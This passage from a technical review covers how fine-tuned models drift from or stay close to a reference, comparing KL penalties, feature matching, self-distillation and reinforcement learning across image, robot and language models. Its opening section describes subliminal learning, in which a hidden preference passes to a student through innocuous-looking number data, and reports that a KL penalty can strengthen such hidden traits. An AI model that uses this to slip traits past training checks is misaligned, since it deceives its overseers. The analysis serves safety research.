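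Researchers disagree about which training methods produce the effect. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition's rank limits how many directions it can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. At one rank, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% without a system prompt.

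Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the peak at intermediate ranks to poorly chosen learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With about 26,000 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning transmitted the preference when given far more data, and Tang and colleagues also observed such transfer in Pythia. Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so their figures show the largest effect they found rather than its usual size.

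Their main result is that penalising the size of the weight change made high-rank students acquire the preference, which those students otherwise barely did. The same happened with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies and derives its loss from the KL-penalised optimum. The researchers selected pairs whose better reply became more likely under a hidden prompt. A larger $\beta$, which holds the student closer to its reference, strengthened the hidden preference, and no preference appeared at small $\beta$. They suggest that adopting the preference is a simpler way to fit the data than learning each example separately, so a penalty that favours simple changes favours the preference. A KL penalty toward the reference therefore can't be relied on to block hidden traits in new training data.

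Subliminal learning gives a reason to expect that matching a fine-tuned model to its reference on some text will also help protect its old abilities on unrelated inputs, because the updates tend to undo part of its drift there too. But neither the theorem nor these experiments guarantee how much drift is undone, and the effect in Kitkana and Arora's network was very weak at each step.

### Repeated self-distillation

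Everything above assumes one teacher and one student. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies what happens when each student becomes the next teacher. The first model is a function fit to noisy data, with a penalty on complexity. Each later model is of the same kind and learns from the previous model's predictions on the same inputs.

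A simplified version with a fixed penalty $c$ shows the mechanism. We can divide the training targets into independent patterns, each with a number $d_i$ that is large for patterns the model fits easily. Each round multiplies pattern $i$ by $d_i/(d_i+c)$, so after $t$ rounds the share that remains is

$$\left(\frac{d_i}{d_i+c}\right)^t$$

| Share left with $c=1$ | 1 round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
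|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pattern, $d=9$ | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Medium pattern, $d=1$ | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Hard pattern, $d=0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.0008 | almost 0 |

Repeated self-distillation discards the hard patterns first. If those patterns are mostly noise, a few rounds improve predictions. Further rounds also remove real structure, and in Mobahi and colleagues' analysis the function eventually collapses to zero. Their version adjusts the penalty each round to keep the fitting error at a set level, but patterns disappear in the same order.

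The complexity penalty on each new model causes this loss, so the result doesn't show that anchoring to a frozen reference erodes abilities.

Replacing the reference after each stage of fine-tuning weakens the guarantee in a different way. Suppose a developer keeps the reverse KL at 0.02 on some inputs in every stage, but measures it from the previous stage's model. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% on those inputs can reach 1.2% after one stage, 4.0% after two and 8.5% after three. If the developer measures from the original model each time, the behaviour's rate on those inputs cannot exceed 1.25%.

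## Evidence from image models

Some of the oldest experiments on matching a model to its earlier self come from image classification. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach a network new categories when its original training images were no longer available. Their method, LwF, uses the new task's images as the comparison inputs:

1. The original network processes every new image, and the program records its probabilities for the old categories.
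2. The developer adds an output layer for the new categories, with random weights, and trains only that layer.
3. All the weights then train together on the new labels and the recorded probabilities.

For example, an object classifier might give a photograph of a kitchen a 40% probability of "stove". LwF trains the network to label the scene "kitchen" through its new output layer and to keep giving "stove" 40% through the old one. The loss for the old layer is Hinton's softened cross-entropy at $T=2$.

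The table shows percentage accuracy on the old task after training on the new one. The last column is for a network trained on both tasks' images, whereas LwF is designed for developers who don't have the old task's images.

| Old task → new task | Original | Fine-tuning | LwF | Both tasks' images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects → indoor scenes | 57.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| Objects → bird species | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
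| Scenes → bird species | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| Objects → handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

In Li and Hoiem's tests on six pairs of photographic datasets, LwF prevented 53% to 72% of the accuracy loss that fine-tuning caused. With digits as the new task, it prevented only 28%. The network had room for both tasks, since training on both sets of images barely reduced accuracy. LwF did worse on digits because it compared the old and new networks on images of digits, and an object classifier's probabilities for a picture of a "7" carry little information about how it tells dogs from cars.

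LwF learned new tasks about as well as fine-tuning did, with accuracy ranging from 1.0 point below fine-tuning to 1.7 points above it. Less Forgetting Learning, an early form of feature matching that penalises changes to the last hidden layer, scored 0.4 to 2.6 points below LwF on every new task. On the old tasks, it ranged from 2.9 points below LwF to 0.7 points above it.

Training the new output layer first also protects the old task, even without matching. When the object classifier was fine-tuned on birds without this step, its accuracy on objects fell to 42.5%. With the step it was 50.9%, and LwF, which adds matching, raised it to 54.7%. The step therefore recovered more than twice as much accuracy as matching added. It probably helps because a random output layer sends arbitrary gradients into the shared weights.

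### Matching features at several layers

*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) studies CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which give an image and its caption similar vectors. The researchers fine-tuned the image encoder on ten classification tasks, including car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and house numbers.

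They measured forgetting with a linear probe. After fine-tuning on one dataset, they froze the encoder, trained a new linear classifier on its features for a different dataset, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original encoder's features. They chose this measure because fine-tuning can misalign the image and text vectors even when the image features still distinguish the categories.

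Their method, LDIFS, adds a feature-matching penalty to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\Phi_S(x_i)-\Phi_R(x_i)\big\|^2$$

The vector $\Phi$ joins the features from five points in the network. Each point contributes 50 image positions with 768 numbers each, so $\Phi$ has 192,000 entries. The program scales each point's vector of 38,400 numbers to length 1 before joining them. The penalty therefore equals twice the sum of five cosine losses. The comparison inputs $x_i$ are the fine-tuning images, as in LwF.

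The main alternative was L2SP, which penalises the squared distance between the old and new weights. Mukhoti and colleagues initialised each method's classifier either from CLIP's text vectors for the class names or by training it on the new task first. The table shows averages over the ten tasks. "New" is percentage accuracy on the new task, and "other" is the average change, in percentage points, in linear-probe accuracy on the other datasets.

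| | Class names: new | Class names: other | Trained first: new | Trained first: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 91.9 | −4.4 | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| Weight penalty (L2SP) | 90.8 | −1.6 | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| Feature penalty (LDIFS) | 92.0 | +0.5 | 91.7 | +0.9 |

LDIFS eliminated forgetting on average without lowering accuracy on the new tasks, while the weight penalty lowered that accuracy by about a point. Training the classifier first helped all three methods and reduced LDIFS's lead over the weight penalty from 2.1 points to 0.6. With that start, LDIFS retained more than the weight penalty on eight of the ten tasks. The weight penalty did better on car models and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Some of these differences are tiny (0.02 points on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten categories), and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of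 method and task.

FLYP, which fine-tunes both encoders with CLIP's original loss, was the most accurate method on the new tasks. It averaged 92.2%, half a point above LDIFS, but lowered accuracy on other tasks by 5.1 points.

The results hold for other encoders too. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned nine models from four families on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs, and LDIFS caused the least forgetting in all nine. With the classifier trained first, the average change with LDIFS on five other datasets ranged from −0.9 to +0.2 points, compared with −4.4 to −1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

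### How protection reached other images

Matching features on satellite images also kept them close to the original model's features on photographs of objects and traffic signs. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that a developer may not need any outside images. As the previous section explains, a low penalty on satellite images doesn't guarantee that features stay close on other images, so the result must depend on how much processing the different kinds of image share.

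After CLIP learned handwritten digits with LDIFS, its linear-probe accuracy on other datasets rose by an average of 2.6 points, whereas fine-tuning alone lowered it by 6.0. LwF had failed in almost the same situation. LDIFS probably did better partly because matching 192,000 feature values from five layers restricts the weights much more than matching a list of class probabilities. When Mukhoti and colleagues matched only the last layer on satellite images, this preserved far less, and the full feature distance stayed large. But the LwF and LDIFS tests also used different models and measures. LwF had to keep the old output layer working, while a linear probe trains a new one.

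The probe can therefore miss a loss that would appear when people use the model. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies an image without a probe by comparing the image's vector with the text vectors of the class names. The table shows how fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, with the classifier trained first, changed accuracy on two other datasets.

| | Car models: probe | Car models: zero-shot | Aerial scenes: probe | Aerial scenes: zero-shot |
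|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −4.4 | −12.4 | −2.0 | −14.1 |
| Weight penalty | +0.2 | −1.3 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| LDIFS | −1.1 | −6.3 | −0.4 | −6.9 |

In this run, LDIFS raised linear-probe accuracy on the other datasets by an average of 0.9 points, despite the six- and seven-point zero-shot losses. The weight penalty preserved zero-shot accuracy better here, but gained two points less on the new task. After fine-tuning on satellite images, however, average zero-shot accuracy rose by 2.1 points with LDIFS and fell by 0.8 with the weight penalty. LDIFS thus retains more information in the features than ordinary fine-tuning does, but the original classifier may no longer be able to use some of it.

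### Stronger baselines and sequences of tasks

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained CLIP on three tasks in turn. Each sequence began with house numbers and ended with aerial scenes, with one of three other datasets in between. The table shows the change in linear-probe accuracy from the best earlier value, averaged over the three sequences.

| | House numbers | Six datasets never used in training |
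|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, classifier trained first | −3.3 | −4.3 |
| LwF | −3.9 | −4.1 |
| ZSCL | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| Weight penalty, classifier trained first | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Retraining on all tasks so far | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| LDIFS, classifier trained first | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Retraining on all the data protected performance on the task whose images it included, but not on the datasets outside the sequence. LDIFS protected both. Of the five established continual-learning methods, ZSCL, which is designed for vision-language models, did best on the datasets outside the sequence, but the weight penalty did better than ZSCL.

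LwF's poor result is surprising, because in Li and Hoiem's tests it always did better on the old task than fine-tuning. Here it did no better than fine-tuning on house numbers. Different starting classifiers or weak tuning may explain part of the difference, so this table is not good evidence that output matching fails on CLIP.

Wise-FT, another strong baseline, needs no matching. It takes a weighted average of the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on satellite images, it reduced the average accuracy loss on five other datasets from 4.1 to 0.8 points. After fine-tuning on house numbers, it reduced the loss from 9.2 to 4.1 points. LDIFS did better, with average changes of +1.2 and −0.2 points, and applying Wise-FT to the LDIFS model improved these to +2.0 and +0.3. Developers can therefore combine the two methods, although the comparison doesn't show how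 averaging the weights affected accuracy on the new tasks.

### Matching neighbourhoods instead of points

Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy-FDA*, argue that LDIFS restricts features too tightly. They want to preserve which images have similar features, since these similarities can contain information that the new task's labels omit. For example, two breeds of white dog may have similar features because of their colour, and a model that learns only to separate the breeds could lose that information.

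For each image in a batch, their method finds the nearest neighbours by the reference model's features. Training then raises the cosine similarity between neighbours in the fine-tuned model and lowers it between the other pairs. For a pair $i,j$ with features $h_i$ and $h_j$ in the fine-tuned model, the loss is

$$\ln\!\left(1+\exp\!\left[w_{ij}\left(b-\frac{\cos(h_i,h_j)}{\tau}\right)\right]\right)$$

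where $w_{ij}$ is the pair's cosine similarity under the reference, with a minus sign if the images are not neighbours, and $\tau$ and $b$ are learned. By default a batch has four images from each of 16 similar-looking classes. The neighbourhoods are larger than four, so each one crosses class boundaries. A small network also generates artificial features, called proxies, to make up for limited data.

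Huang and colleagues report much less forgetting with their method than with LDIFS on ten classification tasks, with no loss of accuracy on the new task. They find that forgetting correlates strongly with a distance between whole feature distributions, and less strongly with the squared distance between individual features.

The feature distribution alignment loss keeps the fine-tuned model less close to its reference than the name suggests. Like CKA, it ignores a rotation of all the features, and its minimum is not at the reference. Suppose two neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in both models, with $\tau=1$ and $b=0$. The loss is 0.42, but it falls to 0.37 if the fine-tuned model makes their features point in exactly the same direction. Unlike squared distance, this loss therefore changes a model that already matches its reference. That may help on new tasks by sharpening useful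 clusters, but then some of the benefit comes from learning better features rather than keeping old ones.

Developers can also restrict which changes are possible instead of penalising them. In *VeFA*, Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) freeze every weight matrix $W$ and train only a scaling factor for each of its input features, so the new matrix is $W(I+\Lambda)$ with $\Lambda$ diagonal. They report less forgetting than with LoRA at similar accuracy on new tasks, and attribute this to the outputs staying within the column space of $W$. But staying within that space does not limit the damage, since a scaling factor of zero deletes a feature entirely and still keeps the outputs there. The small number of trainable values may better explain the reduced forgetting.

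### Robot policies

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot controller built from a model that processes images and text. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning to control a robot damages the original model's ability to recognise things. They compared OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter controller, with PrismaticVLM, the vision-language model it was built from.

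In the researchers' test, a simulated arm has to place a carrot on one of several boards, following an instruction such as "Put the object on the star." The carrot always lies where the arm can grasp it reliably, so most failures should come from choosing the wrong board. The eight tasks cover shapes, colours, traffic signs, laundry symbols, weather icons, arrows, public signs, and odd and even numbers. The researchers ask the original model whether the named board is visible and where it is.

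OpenVLA did much worse than PrismaticVLM in almost every category, with the largest drops for traffic signs, arrows, public signs and weather icons. It did as well as the original on colours. The two tests differ, and a robot may recognise a sign but fail to act on it. Given the colour result, this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because choosing a blue board requires the same movements as choosing one with a traffic sign. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that robot training data often require attention to colour but rarely contain the other symbols.

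To reduce the damage, they add a feature-matching loss when fine-tuning OpenVLA on a new set of robot tasks. A separately trained vision model computes features for the training images in advance, and the loss aligns OpenVLA's middle-layer features with these through a projector. On simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, scenes or instructions, this improved the success rate by up to 10% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, a gain that would raise a 50% success rate to 55%.

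The outside teacher makes sense because OpenVLA has already lost some visual knowledge before this fine-tuning begins, and matching it to its own earlier copy would preserve that loss. But an outside teacher can also add visual features OpenVLA never had, so better performance in new scenes doesn't show how much old knowledge the matching saved. A comparison using PrismaticVLM as the teacher would separate these effects better.

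### Does the student use the teacher's method?

Two models can give the same answers but compute them differently. Suppose a teacher outputs $x_1$, a student outputs $x_2$, and $x_1 = x_2$ in every training example. The output loss is zero, but on the input $(1,0)$ the teacher returns 1 and the student returns 0.

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues drew attention to students that fail to match their teachers. Wu, Lubana and colleagues write in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* that several such studies found that students seldom make the same errors as their teachers. To investigate why, they built images with three clues to the correct class. Each image joined a small photograph to a picture of clothing, and could also contain a box of random pixels whose position indicated the class. They could include or remove each clue separately, so they could tell which ones a model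 used.

The researchers trained teachers and students of the same architecture on all seven possible combinations of clues, then tested every pair on all seven. With ordinary output matching, students relied on the box whenever both models had trained with it, and ignored the photograph and the clothing. The teachers had the same bias. But students could also learn a clue that their teacher had never used. If the teacher had learned to use the box and the student's images contained both the box and the clothing, the teacher's answers also served as labels for the clothing.

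Wu and colleagues tried two stricter losses. One also matches the Jacobian, the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. In the two-input example, these are $(1,0)$ for the teacher and $(0,1)$ for the student, so the loss penalizes the difference. Wu and colleagues note that matching derivatives has the same effect as matching outputs on slightly noisy inputs, so it improves the match partly by comparing the models on more inputs. The other loss is contrastive and trains the student so that its features can be used to identify which teacher features came from the same image.

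Both losses made students less likely to pick up clues that the teacher didn't use, though neither transferred the teacher's method perfectly. The contrastive loss brought students' outputs closest to the teacher's, but it also made students worse at learning clues, other than the box, that were in both models' training data.

A fine-tuned model has an advantage over these students because it starts with the reference's method. It could still switch methods during fine-tuning, and an output penalty wouldn't detect the switch if the old and new clues always agree in the comparison images. Feature matching should make the switch harder because it also compares the intermediate steps. The LDIFS experiments don't test this directly, since a linear probe measures whether features can separate the categories, not which clues they depend on.

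## Evidence from language models: closeness and forgetting

The claim that models forget less when they stay closer to a reference model, whatever method trained them, is separate from the claim that adding a KL penalty reduces forgetting. A correlation between closeness and retention doesn't show that a penalty would help, because a model can stay close for other reasons. Reinforcement learning, for example, often keeps a model close without any penalty, and much of the evidence comes from comparing it with supervised fine-tuning.

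### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, whose first author later led the work on SDFT, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some models by supervised fine-tuning, using example answers from stronger models for mathematics and chemistry, and others by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no KL penalty. They then measured each model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

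A model that has learned little has usually forgotten little too, so a single run of each method would be a poor comparison. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With GRPO, scores on earlier tasks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With fine-tuning, those scores fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops. The robot controller OpenVLA showed the same pattern when the researchers taught it to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Using larger models didn't remove the problem, as fine-tuning on chemistry gave a similar trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

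Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the forward KL between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's inputs, which a developer can measure without any old data. In the language models, a quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

Training language models to convergence hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so the researchers also built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network to label images of clothing and images of digits. Any digit label counted as correct if it was odd or even like the digit in the image, so an image of a 4 had five correct labels, much as a question can have many good answers. The researchers then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The table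 shows how well a quadratic curve in each quantity predicted that loss.

| Quantity | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared weight change, weighted by Fisher information from the old task | 0.58 |
| Squared change in hidden activations | 0.55 |
| Absolute weight change | 0.34 |

The direction of the KL made little difference. The Fisher-weighted result is more surprising, because the full Fisher penalty approximates the KL on the old task when the weights change only slightly. Either the weights moved too far for the approximation to hold, or the weighted sum left out too much of the full matrix.

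The low score for activations suggests that distance between hidden states is a poor gauge of forgetting. That distance counts changes that never affect the output and misses changes to later weights. This implies that a penalty on hidden states wouldn't act directly on the output layer's weights. In the language models, however, the similarity of representations did distinguish the two methods. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a variant of CKA that compares only nearby inputs measured a similarity of 0.94 to the original model after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after fine-tuning, at similar accuracy on the new task.

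An $R^2$ of 0.96 is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because the roughly 500 data points per method include snapshots from the middle of training. KL and forgetting both tend to grow during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't yet explain why a large KL on a new task should damage old abilities.

### Choosing labels that keep the network close

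A stronger test in the small network changed the labels instead of the algorithm. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the original network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. A student that always answers "0" and a student that gives all five even digits equally often both get the parity right every time, but the first has a reverse KL from the original of $\ln(1/0.18)=1.71$ and the second only $\ln(1/0.9)=0.11$.

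The researchers drew "oracle" labels from the original network's distribution, restricted to correct answers. This is the hard conditioning described earlier, and it gives the smallest possible reverse KL for a student that never errs. (The paper defines the labels by forward KL, which is infinite for any such student if the original network ever errs, but dropping the infinite terms gives the same labels.) Supervised fine-tuning on oracle labels retained more than reinforcement learning did and gave the best trade-off of any method in the experiment. Fine-tuning on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning.

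So supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause more forgetting. Forgetting here depends on which of the many correct distributions the student learns. This is good evidence that a nearby target reduces forgetting, though only in a three-layer network for which the researchers could list the correct answers. It isn't evidence about what happens when the training examples point to a distant target and a penalty pulls the student back toward the reference model.

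### Why training on the model's own answers helps

Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in at least two ways. It trains on the model's own answers, and it also lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences with four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Correct answers only | Wrong answers too |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
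| Answers from other sources | Fine-tuning | SimPO |

The methods in the top row caused less forgetting and reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL than those in the bottom row. The two methods within each row had similar trade-offs, so learning from mistakes was not the source of the advantage.

Their theoretical explanation begins with a model that samples answers and keeps only the correct ones. The distribution of kept answers has the smallest reverse KL from the model of any distribution that gives only correct answers. They prove that if the model learns this distribution, samples again and repeats, it converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the one it started from. The proof assumes that each update fits the kept answers almost completely, and that the possible models form a family with a particular geometry. They note that neural networks generally don't have this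 geometry.

Small gradient steps also violate the assumption about updates, as the earlier three-reply example shows. The closest model with 90% accuracy keeps the reference's 3:1 ratio between the two correct replies and has a reverse KL of 0.55. But if the logits are trained by small gradient steps on expected reward, the more common correct reply gains probability faster, and the ratio reaches about 8:1 at 90% accuracy and 24:1 at 99%. The reverse KL at 90% is 0.61, slightly above the minimum and far below the 1.37 of the student that learned mostly reply 3. On-policy training therefore stays close to the reference in this case but doesn't find the closest solution.

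### The same gap in other models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the examples for fine-tuning. The table shows the change in accuracy on the new task, followed by the average change on the others, in percentage points.

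| | Instructions | General knowledge | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Models learned more from fine-tuning than from GRPO on instructions and, narrowly, on general knowledge with Qwen, but they forgot more in every case. On a separate chat test, Llama's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after GRPO on puzzles, and never after fine-tuning on the same puzzles. The fall to zero may mean the model had started answering every request like a puzzle, rather than that it had lost everything it knew.

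Chen and colleagues connect these results to the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL. Because forward KL is usually described as mode-covering, one might expect fine-tuning to preserve more than reinforcement learning does.

To see why it doesn't, they simulated a target made of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. A model with a single bell curve has to leave the old position to reach the new one, and reverse KL then loses slightly more of the overlap with the old curve (0.70) than forward KL does (0.64). If the model already has two curves, reverse KL can move the spare curve to the new position and leave the old one almost untouched, while forward KL loses 0.12 of the overlap. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when they moved the new behaviour farther from the spare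 curve.

The simulation changes the training data as well as the direction of the KL. The forward runs train only on samples of the new behaviour, while the reverse runs train on the model's own samples, which include its old behaviour. As explained earlier, the protection against forgetting in Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's version of this model also comes from what the target contains, not from the direction of the KL.

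They also show when learning the new behaviour disturbs an old one the model already has right. The disturbance comes only from outputs that could belong to either behaviour. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the probability of assigning an output to the wrong curve is at most a constant times $e^{-\delta^2/8}$. The exponential factor is 0.14 at $\delta=4$ and 0.0003 at $\delta=8$. The bound doesn't account for the fact that two behaviours in a language model share weights even if they never produce the same text.

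### Where closeness fails to predict forgetting

Chen and colleagues also checked whether forward KL on the new task predicts forgetting in their smaller models. The table gives this KL and then the average number of points lost on other tasks. "Own answers" means fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model wrote.

| | Own answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
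| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, puzzles | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, puzzles | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of fine-tuning, the model with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. KL predicts forgetting even less well between tasks. Llama lost nothing on other tasks at a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on puzzles, but lost 26 points at a KL of 61.1 after fine-tuning on instructions. Answer length may be part of the reason, since the KL of a whole answer adds up over its tokens. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52.

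Padmanabhan and colleagues ran a similar check on their document-learning experiments. For models trained with several methods, they measured the KL per token from the original model on the training documents and correlated it with the points lost on two older skills.

| | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news articles | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical documents | −0.54 | +0.39 |
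| Qwen2.5-7B, news articles | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical documents | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that models farther from the original forgot less, which is the opposite of what *RL's Razor* predicts. But each correlation comes from only six models, as the researchers point out. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. Fine-tuning Llama on them didn't change its instruction-following score.

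These results are consistent with each other if KL on the new task is a coarse measure of forgetting. It separates GRPO from fine-tuning, where the KL often differs by a factor of ten or more, but it doesn't reliably rank methods with similar KLs. The same KL can also accompany little forgetting on one task and heavy forgetting on another.

### Adding a penalty

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GRPO normally included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Removing it barely changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Since the models in *RL's Razor* also retained their abilities without a penalty, the penalty can't explain reinforcement learning's advantage. These experiments are weaker evidence about whether a penalty reduces forgetting, because GRPO usually caused so little forgetting that there was almost none to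 prevent.

Supervised fine-tuning is a better test because it causes more forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, which they describe as relatively strong, and kept the learning rate at which the model had learned the most facts. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the runs described earlier, in which they used no penalty and chose among ten learning rates to limit forgetting. Each entry gives the average change in instruction following, mathematics and coding, calculated from their results, followed by the score on new facts.

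| | Fine-tuning | With KL penalty | Learning rate chosen to limit forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Qwen2.5-7B | −16.5 / 40.9 | −12.3 / 40.1 | −1.8 / 36.3 |
| News, Llama 3.1 8B | −10.6 / 35.1 | −11.4 / 33.7 | −1.2 / 33.9 |
| News, Qwen2.5-3B | −12.2 / 44.6 | −1.8 / 37.4 | −1.2 / 38.5 |
| News, Qwen3-8B | −9.2 / 35.4 | −7.1 / 30.8 | −1.1 / 32.6 |
| Biomedical, Qwen2.5-7B | −8.4 / 77.4 | −2.6 / 78.4 | +0.8 / 73.1 |
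| Biomedical, Llama 3.1 8B | −3.3 / 80.8 | −7.1 / 81.3 | −3.3 / 80.8 |
| Biomedical, Qwen2.5-3B | −5.3 / 73.1 | −6.9 / 67.8 | −2.1 / 64.4 |
| Biomedical, Qwen3-8B | +1.6 / 88.7 | +0.9 / 85.1 | +1.6 / 88.7 |

The penalty reduced forgetting in four of the eight settings and increased it in the other four. On the news articles, it cut the average loss from 12.1 points to 8.2 and lowered the average score on new facts from 39.0 to 35.5. A better learning rate gave nearly the same score on new facts, 35.3, with an average loss of 1.3 points.

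This comparison favours the learning rate, because the researchers tried ten values of it and only one strength of penalty. They also chose among the ten using the same test scores that they then compared. The table doesn't show how well a tuned penalty would work, or a penalty combined with a lower learning rate. It does show that adding a penalty without changing anything else is unreliable.

One possible reason is that a forward KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 still leaves the best student very close to the documents, even though the penalty may look strong next to those in reinforcement learning. By the formula for the optimum, that student is a mixture with 91% of its weight on the documents and 9% on the reference.

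The mixture model may also explain why the learning rate matters so much. Suppose old and new behaviour never overlap, and the training data contain only the new behaviour. Gradient descent then lowers the logit of the old behaviour's share at a rate equal to that share. If we measure training by learning rate times number of steps, the share takes about 10 units to fall from 50% to 10% and another 11 to fall to 5%. Training would eventually remove the old behaviour, but a run with a small learning rate ends long before that.

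However, a low learning rate can keep a model from learning the new task well enough. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers, reducing the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ lessened forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

### Reinforcement learning can also forget

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is. One of those studies trained a vision-language model on datasets two to seven years older than the model, so similar material may have been in its pretraining data. Another relied on a single jigsaw task. Their benchmark, MRCL, contains five sets of questions about images, released between May and October 2025 and covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The researchers chose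 tasks on which the model scored poorly before training, and it generally gave the correct answers lower probabilities than it did on the older benchmark.

On these tasks, GRPO did cause forgetting. A KL penalty reduced the average loss on previous tasks from about 11 points to 6.5, though it also reduced learning. So a penalty can reduce forgetting even when it compares the models only on the current task.

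The disagreement with *RL's Razor* is partly about what counts as an old ability. *RL's Razor* tested knowledge and skills that the model had before training, whereas MRCL tests skills that GRPO had taught it only one to four tasks earlier. Recently learned skills may be more fragile. Similarly, Padmanabhan's group found that fine-tuning mostly damaged the skills that models had gained in chat training. But training on a sequence of tasks with GRPO doesn't always cause forgetting. In the comparison with SDPO described earlier, the model trained with GRPO on four subjects in sequence ended up scoring higher than the original model in every category.

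These studies also differ in the inputs on which the penalty compares the models. Forward-KL penalties had large benefits in the experiments with correctness-conditioned KL, but the program in those experiments had access to stored prompts from the old task.

### Restricting the weights instead

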